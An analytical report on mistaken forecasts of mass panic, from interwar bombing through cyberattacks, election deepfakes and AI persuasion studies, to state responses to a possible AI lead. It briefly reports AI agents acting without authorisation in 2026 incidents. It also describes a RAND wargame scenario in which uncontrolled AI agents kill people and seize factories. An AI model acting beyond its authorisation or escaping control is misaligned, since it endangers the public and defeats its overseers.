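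The German case depends most on whether unhappy citizens could force a change of policy. The bombing did make people miserable, frightened and doubtful of victory, but Trenchard and Douhet said little about how a frightened machinist in Essen would then make Hitler stop fighting. The machinist would need to blame the government more than the enemy, find others who agreed, and act with them despite the police. Their action would then have to threaten leaders who expected to lose everything by surrendering. As with Douhet's other assumptions, the forecast would fail if any one of these steps failed.

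Similarly, in 1914, people who dreaded the war still fought in it. The British forecast provides no test of this explanation, because the mass breakdown that was supposed to force the government to act never happened.

### What disaster research says about panic

After the Second World War, sociologists began to study how people behave in fires, floods and explosions. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) reviews this work. Some writers use "panic" to mean extreme and groundless fear, while others mean flight in which people abandon ordinary social rules, as when a parent leaves a child behind. Most researchers agree that panic in either sense is rare, brief and limited to a few people. It also seems to depend on some hope of escape, since people in a sunken submarine see no way out and do not stampede.

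A Swedish study shows that the media can report a panic that did not happen. A radio station broadcast a fictional news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant, and other media soon reported widespread panic. When researchers surveyed the audience, they found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the story at all, fewer than 1 per cent had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, describes a harder test of whether crowds panic, a 1977 fire at a Kentucky nightclub that killed 165 people. About 1,200 were in the main room. Most filed calmly towards two side exits, and the pushing and screaming began only when smoke and flames reached them. More people would have lived if the crowd had felt urgency sooner. Clarke also reports that Quarantelli, after nearly 700 field studies by the research centre he co-founded, could think of only a very few marginal cases of panic.

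Clarke acknowledges that nobody has made a full statistical survey of disasters. A strict definition of panic also excludes a good deal of harmful fear. For example, Rhodes reports from Jones's talk that six of eight people who died as a result of Iraqi missile attacks in 1991 had suffocated by misusing their gas masks. Most of the disasters that sociologists have studied were also over within hours or days, unlike a bombing campaign. Still, according to Clarke, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found little chaos even in bombed cities, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

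Officials have nevertheless continued to expect panic. In interviews for *Whose crisis?*, a study of pandemic influenza, public health officers and medical staff worried that an outbreak would make people panic, but some of the behaviour they described did not appear in the 2009 pandemic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* argued that the idea of a fragile public suited organisations that wanted a larger role in managing crises. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, go further and suggest that elites may fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves, though they call their argument "evocative, not definitive". The British Cabinet may have panicked in July 1917, when it met after a raid on London. The head of the army said that from the mood of the meeting "one would have thought the whole world was coming to an end".

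Ordinary people hold the belief too, which counts against explaining it only by elites' contempt for the masses. Drury, Novelli and Stott surveyed 448 people in Britain for *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (2013). Football stewards, students and other members of the public agreed that crowds panic in emergencies, while police officers and civilian safety professionals neither agreed nor disagreed. All five groups thought that instinct and emotion overwhelm reason in a crowd. People who held such views were more likely to favour coercive or paternalistic ways of managing an emergency.

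Expecting panic can do harm if it leads officials to withhold information. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/Nuclear Incident* warns that people who do not know why they must undress and wash may refuse, so officials who withhold information could create the disorder they feared. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) found 21 relevant works. Thirteen were theoretical, and only one compared the strategies preferred by believers and non-believers in the myths.

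### Did the forecasts prevent what they predicted?

A forecast of disaster can prove wrong because people took precautions in response to it. Britain moved children out of its cities and built shelters because officials expected slaughter, so perhaps the forecasters deserve some credit for fewer people dying than they predicted.

A rough calculation suggests that precautions could account for much of the error in the casualty rate, but not all of it. Titmuss's figures imply that the population of Greater London was about a fifth smaller in mid-1941 than before the war. With a fifth fewer people under the same bombs, a rate of 50 casualties per ton would fall to 40. About half the people in South London with a shelter nearby were using it, and the Ministry of Home Security's estimate for the area implies that someone in a shelter ran roughly a third of the risk of someone outside. In November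 1940 about 40 per cent of inner Londoners slept in a shelter of some kind, which would bring the rate down from 40 to about 29. The actual rate in large cities was 15 to 20. The calculation also tends to overstate the effect of precautions, since many Londoners had sheltered during the raids that produced the original figure.

It is harder to say whether precautions prevented panic. Titmuss calls evacuation and shelters "safety-valves". People knew they could leave if the strain became unbearable, which may have helped many of them stay. Rest centres and compensation grants helped those who lost their homes. The argument is plausible, but nobody can test it by comparing London with a similar city that had none of these things.

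Fear of panic also held back some precautions. The government, for example, worried about deep shelters, and Londoners took over the Underground stations in September 1940 before it accepted people sleeping there.

The objection is weaker in the other two cases. In 1914 the French government decided not to arrest the agitators on its list, and almost all the reservists reported anyway. In Germany the forecasters were also the attackers, and they were trying to make their prediction come true. German shelters and evacuation may have reduced the effect of the attacks, but a forecast about a country at war should have allowed for them.

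### Remembered failures and forgotten successes

Historians write about the forecast of a knock-out blow because it failed so strikingly. A correct forecast of a dull outcome gives them little to write about. Suppose officials make 100 forecasts and 70 turn out right. If historians write up half of the 30 failures but only 5 of the successes, a reader will find 15 failures and 5 successes and conclude that officials are wrong three-quarters of the time.

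Some forecasts were good. The elder Moltke expected a long war, Milne expected raids to harden people, and the Barcelona psychiatrist Mira reported that bombing had produced little hysteria. But picking these out afterwards is also selective, because when enough people make predictions, somebody will be right. A minister in 1938 could not easily have known that Mira would be right.

The remedy is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and score all of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this with 284 experts on politics and economics, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that simple statistical rules generally outperformed them. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found better results in 2014 for 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Events the analysts called likely usually happened, and the analysts tended to be underconfident.

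Neither study was about how civilians respond to a new weapon, and no one seems to have made a comparable count of forecasts about that. One could start by listing every prediction in the papers of the Committee of Imperial Defence and scoring the dull ones as well as the famous ones. The result might be less one-sided than the story of the predicted panic that did not happen, since the same planners underestimated how many people would lose their homes.

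## Predicted and observed reactions to cyberattacks and AI-made fakes

From the early 2010s, American officials warned of cyberattacks that would paralyse the country, and in 2024 many experts expected AI-made fakes to disrupt elections around the world. So far, both have done much less damage than predicted. As with the raids on London, people's reactions to what happened are therefore only weak evidence of how they would react to the damage that was forecast.

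### Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, gave the best-known warning to business leaders in New York. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), he said that simultaneous attacks on several parts of the country's infrastructure, combined with a physical attack, would be a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would kill people and "paralyze and shock the nation". According to Security Magazine, he also said that a cyberattack could be as destructive as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

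In his speech, Panetta predicted both physical damage and a public reaction, but offered evidence only about the damage. He mentioned intruders who had already got into the control systems of American infrastructure, and said nothing about how people behave when the power or water fails. He also gave no date or probability, so no later event can prove him wrong.

Panetta had reasons to make the threat vivid. A cybersecurity bill he wanted Congress to pass had stalled in the Senate that August, and the military's Cyber Command was only two years old. Stone's *How Leon Panetta's 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' warning shaped Cyber Command* credits the warning with helping to shape the country's cyber strategy. Garamone's *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense* (2012) noted that Panetta had used the phrase many times before, including in testimony to Congress. Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals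 'Classified' Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* called the speech "heated rhetoric". Panetta's motives resemble the interwar Air Staff's, but a defence secretary also has a duty to consider the worst.

### What happened when systems failed

On 23 December 2015, attackers hacked three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 230,000 customers. Engineers restored it by hand within about six hours. Nobody seems to have surveyed the customers, so the case is much better evidence about the predicted damage than about the predicted public shock. Missiles and drones have since done far more harm to Ukraine's grid.

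The shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 provides more evidence of how people behave. The pipeline normally carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Criminals locked some of the company's business computers and demanded a ransom. Managers shut the pipeline as a precaution, paid about $4.4 million and restarted it five days later. In the meantime, drivers rushed to fill up. The price-tracking company GasBuddy estimated that demand in five south-eastern states rose by about 40 per cent, and more than 10,000 filling stations ran out of fuel. Stations ran dry even in Florida, which gets most of its fuel by sea, so some drivers were reacting more to the news than to any loss of supply.

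The press called this panic buying, and a few people did dangerous things, such as storing petrol in unsuitable containers. But a driver who expects everyone else to fill up has a good reason to do the same. Suppose each car uses a tank of fuel every ten days and the average tank is half full. If all drivers top up on the same day, filling stations must sell five days' worth of fuel that day, although the average driver buys only half a tank. Most drivers were therefore not panicking, in the sense of ignoring practical options, but together they caused a worse shortage than the one they feared. Interwar planners, who expected the danger to come from hysterical crowds, would probably have missed this risk.

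Colonial's managers paid the ransom, and the US government responded to the attack by imposing new security rules on pipelines. Because the criminals demanded money from a company, the case doesn't show whether a government would make a political concession to keep fuel flowing.

A much larger failure on 28 April 2025 cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, in many places for ten hours or more. Some people suspected a cyberattack at first, but investigators traced the blackout to voltage problems in the grid. Reporters described stranded passengers and a rush for radios, batteries and cash, but also volunteers directing traffic and neighbours gathering in the streets. These are anecdotes about one day in spring, and people could react very differently to a week without heating in January.

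### Experiments with staged attacks

Since serious cyberattacks are rare, researchers have shown people fictional ones. *Cyberterrorism* (Gross, Canetti and Vashdi, 2017) reports three studies run between 2013 and 2016, with 1,124, 909 and 592 participants. Participants watched video clips of simulated attacks, some deadly and others causing only economic loss. Both kinds left viewers more stressed and anxious. Viewers also reconsidered their confidence in public institutions and became more willing to put security ahead of liberty.

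A later experiment separated the method of attack from the harm it did. In October 2018 Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, recruited 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Most watched a professionally made news bulletin about an attack on the railways, in one of four versions chosen at random:

- a cyberattack derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten
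- a conventional attack did the same
- a cyberattack led to the theft of tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards
- a conventional attack led to the same theft

A fifth group saw no bulletin. Everyone then answered questions about their feelings and about striking back with missiles or cyberattacks.

All four bulletins made people angrier and more anxious than the group that saw nothing. Support for retaliation was about as high after the deadly cyberattack as after the deadly conventional one. After the cyber theft it was about 0.4 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 6. The difference came mainly from Britain and Israel, while Americans' support hardly varied with the bulletin.

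The group that saw no bulletin supported retaliation as strongly as the groups whose bulletins reported deaths. Shandler and colleagues suspected that people who saw no bulletin had imagined a terrible attack, and a follow-up with 737 people confirmed it. This complicates the paper's claim that deadly cyberattacks "trigger" support for retaliation, because reading about one did not raise support above the level in the group that saw no bulletin. Reading about a cyber theft lowered support, presumably because it gave people something milder to think about. The results also suggest that a pollster who asks about "a major cyberattack" without describing it may mostly be measuring reactions to the worst case.

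Shandler and colleagues concluded that anger, rather than anxiety or a sense of threat, links an attack to the wish to retaliate. Angrier people wanted harsher retaliation, but the experiment randomised only the bulletins, so this may be because some people are quicker both to anger and to favour force. The researchers calculated, however, that such a hidden difference would have to be implausibly large to explain the result.

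If people usually respond with anger, using cyberattacks to punish them may harden their opinion against the attacker. The experiments cannot confirm this, because the researchers didn't ask participants whether they would give in. The railway bulletins also didn't identify the attackers, so viewers had nobody to give in to. Doubt about who is responsible also seems to restrain people, since Jardine and Porter (cited by Shandler and colleagues) found much less support for retaliation when the source of a cyberattack was unclear.

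Support for surveillance may depend more on how threatened people feel than on the kind of attack. *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance* reports a virtual-reality experiment in which participants who saw little threat to their country supported surveillance more after a conventional attack than after a cyberattack. The gap was smaller among those who saw a serious threat.

Shandler et al. (2023), in *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation*, pooled their research group's experiments and rejected the common view that cyberattacks are at best a nuisance. Pooling reduces the influence of chance but does not remove weaknesses that all the experiments share. The most important of these is that participants were watching a screen.

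Someone watching a staged news bulletin still has electricity, a working bank card and neighbours who are behaving normally. The researcher records the reaction within minutes and then explains that the attack was fictional, so the study can't show whether anger lasts or turns into fatigue. For ethical reasons, Shandler and colleagues also excluded people with post-traumatic stress or recent trauma, who might react most strongly to a real attack. A questionnaire given to one person at a time also can't reproduce a fuel shortage, in which people watch what others are doing.

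These experiments are better at showing which features of an attack matter than at predicting how strongly the public would react. We can reasonably conclude from the railway bulletins that deaths make people more willing to retaliate than theft does, but the average score is a much less reliable forecast of how many citizens would demand missile strikes after a real derailment.

IGCC's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* describes a survey of the public after a real attack, in which criminals disabled computers at a hospital in Düsseldorf in 2020. The authorities regarded the attack as a failure, but the researchers argue that such attacks can still reduce trust in government. This suggests that counting physical damage would miss a political effect, though lower trust falls far short of pressure to surrender.

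### Fakes in the elections of 2024

For its *Global Risks Report 2024*, published in January 2024, the World Economic Forum surveyed 1,490 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum noted that close to three billion people would be able to vote in that period. It warned that false content, which AI had made easier to produce, could undermine the legitimacy of new governments and lead to violent protest.

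Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had already argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that such fears were overblown. They thought the supply of false stories already exceeded demand, so making more of them cheaply would change little.

Counts made after the elections mostly support the sceptics. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 widely spread cases of AI-made fakes or other AI-enabled disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined. It found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates.

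Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their own speeches. Most of the deceptive deepfakes would have been cheap to make without AI. The cases came from a list compiled by journalists at *Wired*, so they leave out fakes that nobody noticed or that spread only in private messages.

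The number of fakes doesn't show their effect on votes, because a fake can spread widely without changing anyone's vote, and a single fake could change many. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party lost, and many commentators treated the loss as proof of what one fake could do. But nobody measured how many voters heard the recording, believed it and changed their minds, and the winning party had campaigned on issues that were already popular.

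The strongest official reaction came in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. The reports were mainly about networks of accounts and hidden promotion, and AI-made fakes were a minor matter at most. Nobody established how many votes the campaign had changed. The court acted on evidence of manipulation, so a forecaster who considered only the effect on voters would have missed the largest consequence, the annulment.

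In March 2022, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Zelensky responded within hours, and no units are known to have surrendered because of the video. The government had warned people two weeks earlier to expect such a fake, which may have helped. The video was also crude, so its failure is little evidence of how people would react to a convincing one. *Do Deepfake Videos Undermine Our Epistemic Trust?* (2023), by John Twomey and colleagues, examined Twitter discussion of deepfakes during the invasion and found a different kind of harm, in which some users had begun dismissing genuine videos as fakes.

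### Newer evidence on persuasion

The forecasts for 2024 were mainly about fake pictures, recordings and articles. There is much stronger evidence that conversation with an AI system changes opinions than that such fakes do.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. One supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

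A larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 AI models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations with the models changed views on political issues considerably more than a short written message did, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

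These experiments measured real changes in opinion, so they avoid some of the problems of studies about imaginary attacks. Their weakness is that the researchers recruited people to have the conversation. If a campaign persuaded only 5 per cent of opposing voters to talk to its chatbot, and each moved by 3.9 points, the average among all opposing voters would move by about 0.2 points. The effect on an election depends largely on how many people choose to talk about politics with an AI system, and on whether rival systems push them in opposite directions. The low count of fakes in 2024 does little to help estimate either of these factors.

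Deepfakes have improved too, and telling people that a video is fake may not stop it from influencing them. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people fake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many viewers relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even after a warning that the video was fake. Votes are harder to change than judgements about a stranger. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 per cent of the vote, but had already been well ahead in the polls.

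### The outages of November 2026

A run of technical failures in November 2026 showed how readily people suspect an attack when there may not have been one. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), lists the main failures. The explanations below come from that report and from *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026).

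| Date | What failed | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and office software | An old defect in a network fix, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration network, which grounded flights for over four hours | A flood of traffic that destabilised old equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug |
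| 17 November | Apple's music and app stores | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified National Security Agency network | Security patches, after which some systems did not restart |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. AI may have contributed indirectly, because it has helped people find many security flaws, and organisations rushing to fix them sometimes break something else.

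Many people online suspected AI anyway. Walker describes users blaming AI agents as soon as the failures began to accumulate. Sabin's *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (2026) reports that when flights stopped, people quickly linked this to an AI tool that the aviation agency was introducing. The suspicion had some basis, since AI agents had acted without authorisation in several incidents that year. Americans were also already uneasy about AI. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) had reported in October that 64 per cent held that view.

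Politicians and commentators speculated too. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the outages. Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages were unconnected. The activist Laura Loomer called them "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" but offered no evidence (Matthews, 2026, *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages*).

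Coincidence is a better explanation than Hawley acknowledged. The monitoring service Downdetector received nearly six million problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. If major outages occur independently at the typical rate, about one week in nine will have three or more.

The best measure of public suspicion is Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, a survey of 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November. Of those surveyed, 46 per cent thought the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack on American infrastructure, 28 per cent thought they were a coincidence, and 26 per cent were unsure. Because the survey measured belief in an attack, it cannot show how many people blamed AI. Also, none of the reported answers clearly fitted someone who thought that hurried patching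 had caused several of the failures.

Some of the 46 per cent may have had a real attack in mind. Rasmussen Reports included "over 100 websites" among the services affected. That same week, according to Matthews, researchers found malicious code in scripts that the software company Optimizely supplied to 178 organisations. If Rasmussen meant those organisations' websites, respondents had to give one answer about both accidents and a confirmed cyberattack.

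People probably wrote most of the online posts about the outages, though bots contributed. Sabin reports an estimate by the monitoring firm PeakMetrics that suspected bots wrote about 30 per cent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. For Workday, a business software company, they wrote 34 per cent of conspiratorial posts and 27 per cent of the others, only a small difference. Delay seems to have encouraged speculation. Speculative posts about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day, when the outage had passed 12 hours, and almost one post in five then offered an alternative explanation.

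Posts and polls measure what people suspected, and those suspicions do not seem to have led to much disorder. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe annoyance, confusion and jokes alongside the conspiracy theories. But nobody had to go without money or fuel for long, so people had less reason to rush for supplies than during the Colonial shutdown.

Attackers were also using AI more that autumn, but the public's reaction to this is hard to isolate. In YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026), a poll from 20 to 23 November, 65 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very worried about major cyberattacks on American computer systems, including 27 per cent who were very worried. They had just lived through the outages, so their answers mix worry about real attacks with worry about failures that many of them wrongly took for attacks.

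## How states might respond to threats based on advanced AI

No state has yet coerced another with a decisive lead in AI, so the evidence on how governments would respond consists of strategic arguments, comparisons with nuclear weapons and a few wargames. By contrast, researchers can study how people reacted to a closed pipeline or a fake video.

### The claim that an AI lead would let one state dictate to others

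The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Bostrom meant the ability to create a permanent world government with a single decision-maker. Bostrom separated this ability from the willingness to use it, but Pimpale requires both, since an advantage that no leader would ever use can hardly be decisive. On this narrower definition, a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continued to advance.

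The claim that a lead in AI would give a state this power has at least five premises, and the last two are entirely forecasts about what governments will do.

| Premise | Is it a forecast about behaviour? |
|---|---|
| The leader's advantage in AI grows faster than rivals can copy it | Partly: it depends on spying and security |
| The leader turns that advantage into working weapons before rivals adapt | Partly: it depends on how fast both governments act |
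| The weapons can prevent nearly all nuclear retaliation | Mostly technical, but rivals will take countermeasures |
| The leader is willing to use or threaten to use them | Yes, by the leading government |
| Rivals give in | Yes, by the other governments |

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) illustrate how a lead in AI could grow. Suppose a company builds an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the company would make a decade of progress in a year. A rival that automated its research a year later would by then be further behind by about nine years of progress at the old pace, unless it had stolen the leader's models.

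They distinguish two kinds of military advantage that could follow. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have far better drones, or cyberweapons that could wreck a rival's infrastructure, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the state had a "strategic monopoly", the rival would be unable to retaliate even with nuclear weapons. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly be a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power.

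### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that states would not wait for a rival to gain a strategic monopoly through superintelligence, meaning an AI system vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. A state building one would endanger every country if it lost control of the system and have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control, so those rivals would have reason to sabotage the project first. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

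Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly serious actions a state could take against a rival's AI projects. It would begin by spying, and might then use hackers or insiders to corrupt training data or make chips fail. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state should expect sabotage and therefore not try for a monopoly. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

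Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, and estimates probabilities for the steps about how governments would behave.

| Premise | Is it a forecast about behaviour? | Delaney's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can find out what the project is doing | Mostly technical | Not separately estimated |
| Sabotage is easier than protection | Mostly technical | Not separately estimated |
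| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | Yes, by China's government | 70% |
| China therefore attacks the project and delays it by at least six months | Yes, by China's government | 60% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | Yes, by its government and voters | 60% |

As with Douhet's four assumptions, the chances multiply, so the combined chance is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising all three by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering them by ten gives 15 per cent.

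The second estimate also leaves out cases where the threat of sabotage is enough to delay the American project, because Delaney counts the premise as true only if attacks cause the delay. Studies of bombing have the same problem with Göring's threat to bomb Prague, which worked without an attack. The 25 per cent may therefore understate the chance that fear of sabotage holds a project back.

There are good reasons to doubt each forecast. China's government might not see the danger in time, because influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. It might also expect to catch up by stealing the finished model. If it did want to act, it would have to choose when, and AI projects grow gradually, with no obvious threshold. Delaney points out that vague threats can still deter. Russia, for example, does not know exactly which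 incursion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

Fear of escalation is a more serious obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither Iran nor China had nuclear weapons at the time, and the United States did not attack China's programme. MAIM, by contrast, requires a government to attack the most valuable project of a rival that can destroy its cities.

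As for the last premise, Delaney expects American voters to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But hawks could present a concession as weakness, and an attack on American soil could rally voters behind their government.

MAIM relies mostly on coercion by denial, which Pape found more effective than punishment in bombing campaigns. That is mildly encouraging for the theory, but the target also has to understand the demand. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the unpredictability of AI training, because a saboteur could pass off damage as an ordinary fault. But engineers who blame a bug will fix it and continue. Secret sabotage can therefore delay a project, but it cannot deter one unless the target government learns who was responsible and why.

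### Surviving nuclear weapons and the American monopoly

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, doubt that a lead in AI would let a state dictate terms to a nuclear power. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, they argued that a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as its "second-strike capability", limits what even a much stronger rival can demand. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all the state's nuclear weapons, cut the communications that control them, or shoot down whatever the state launched in reply.

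AI could help with each of these tasks, for example by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors to find submarines. But the attacker would need to find every submarine and mobile launcher at once. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and AI gives an attacker a 95 per cent chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real target, so it would not know whether the 95 per cent estimate was correct.

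The defender can also use cheap countermeasures, such as decoy launchers, netting over roads and recordings of submarine noise. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve deception more than detection. If so, AI would make a disarming strike harder.

Strategists disagree about how much it would matter to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long put more value on limiting the damage, since losing twenty cities would be much worse than losing two. If leaders take the second view, AI could make their threats more credible well before it made retaliation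 impossible.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani use the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, as their historical example. Pimpale notes that some senior officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build nuclear weapons, but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise. Winter-Levy says that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

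The monopoly did not bring much Soviet compliance either. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a finding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Soviet troops did leave northern Iran in 1946 under American and United Nations pressure, but it is unclear whether the bomb influenced the withdrawal.

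These years are weaker evidence about compliance than they first appear, because the United States never publicly told the Soviet Union to obey or face atomic attack. For most of the period, the United States had a few dozen bombs or fewer, while the Soviet army could threaten western Europe. The case mainly shows that a government may decline to exploit a great advantage. Pimpale's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires the will to use it, so by that definition the United States did not have one. Leaders might be more willing to use an AI weapon that could disable a rival's forces without killing millions of people.

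### Could progress outrun a rival's ability to adapt?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could weaken their argument. They think the outcome depends on whether the leading state can turn advances in AI into military power faster than its rivals can protect their nuclear forces. Rivals would notice if the leader filled the oceans with sensors or built a vast missile defence, but they might not notice if it became much better at analysing satellite images it already had. But the leader's armed forces would need time to test a new system and learn to trust it.

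*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the speed of technological change is a reason for concern. If the United States had acquired a modern long-range missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, each side might have been tempted to strike first. In reality, the technology improved slowly enough for both to adapt. The essay argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which is of little use if the state cannot develop advanced AI itself. It concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry. It describes Russia as more vulnerable in the long run, because its economy could become obsolete, and smaller nuclear powers as the most vulnerable.

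*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how AI could weaken deterrence by making interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defender has the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

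Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies do not quite support a tenfold fall in costs. Research and administration, the work AI could most easily take over, account for about 50 to 70 per cent of the companies' spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale argues that parts would become cheaper because design and testing make up much of their price, but this is a further assumption.

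The sabotage argument also depends on how fast AI advances. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within weeks, a rival might have no time to notice and respond. If the advance took many years, the leader might never get far enough ahead to alarm anyone. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to act.

Governments may also react before any of these weapons exist. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the risks countries take depend on their beliefs about technological progress as well as on the progress itself. Pimpale expects frightened states to build more warheads and prepare to launch them at the first warning. A false belief that a rival is ahead could therefore also be dangerous.

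### Wargames about AI crises

RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises on AI crises in which players take the roles of senior officials and have two hours to advise the president. Girven, one of the researchers, counted 52 sessions using nine scenarios.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were taking over factories around the world.

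The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed an AI system acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive responses.

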